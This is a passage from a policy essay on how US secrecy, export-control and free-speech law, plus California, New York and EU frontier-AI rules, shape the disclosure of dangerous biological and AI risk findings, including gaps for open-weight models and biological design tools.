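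American policy has also favoured open science since 1985, when the president directed that the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control, the government was to impose it by classifying the work. This helps explain why the government's biosecurity advisers could only ask *Science* and *Nature* to hold back details of the H5N1 experiments.

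### The legal limits on secrecy

American officials can ordinarily classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it, so a company's own biological test results usually cannot be classified. If a government laboratory runs the test, the results may be classified, and the company may be unable to publish them. Involving government testers can therefore improve a test but reduce what the public learns about it.

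Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons can be secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 a federal judge used this law to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

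American export controls can make it harder to include foreign reviewers in graded disclosure, even when they are better qualified than the available Americans. The controls restrict sending certain technical information about dangerous biology to foreigners, but they generally don't cover information that is already freely available to the public. A developer might therefore need a licence to send a sensitive detail to one vetted scientist abroad, although the same control would no longer apply once the detail was public. Another law could still restrict publication.

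American free-speech law also makes it very hard for the government to block publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers. An official who doesn't want a private researcher to disclose the binding barrier to misuse will usually have to persuade her, or rely on conditions in a grant or contract she has accepted.

The same principle can protect companies from having to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of another California law, which required social media companies to report how they handled certain kinds of content. An AI developer could argue that requiring it to make statements about catastrophic risk is similar. California would probably reply that it is asking for facts about a product, which courts are more willing to let states require.

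### What the rules miss

The laws treat open-weight models much like closed ones, but the timing of disclosure matters far more for open-weight models because anyone may have downloaded them before the full report arrives. California lets a company publish its risk summary on the same day as the model. Under the EU's Code, a company can submit its full model report up to 15 business days after release if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and has received an interim report.

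Many open-weight developers also fall below the size limits. A common rule of thumb for estimating training operations is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (small pieces of text), then by six. A model that uses all of its 500 billion parameters for every token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is six times the EU's threshold but below the American one. Someone who downloads a very large model and trains it a little further probably escapes the American laws too, because they have used little computing power themselves, but the wording of those laws leaves some doubt.

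A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations still has few duties if its revenue is below $500 million. In California, it must report critical incidents and publish basic facts, such as the languages a model supports, but it doesn't have to publish thresholds or test results. The law's main penalties apply only to larger companies, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident doesn't face the same fine.

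Academic groups rarely reach either limit, and New York also exempts research at its own universities. This spares small laboratories a lot of paperwork, but a university group can discover a technical barrier to misuse and publish it without telling any of the officials these laws empower.

Biological design tools, which help scientists design proteins or genetic sequences, fall almost entirely outside these laws. All three state laws cover only models designed for "generality of output", and the EU's duties concern general-purpose models. Evo 2, a large model trained on DNA and published in 2025, took around 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about 2% of the American limit. Raising or lowering that limit would therefore matter less than defining these tools by what they can do. But a legal definition precise enough to identify the most dangerous ones would create an attention hazard.

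Most countries, including the United Kingdom, have no comparable law, though the United Kingdom has a well-known testing institute. New York claims authority over any frontier model that operates even partly in the state, so it can impose duties on some foreign developers. Collecting a fine from a company with no office or customers there would be much harder.
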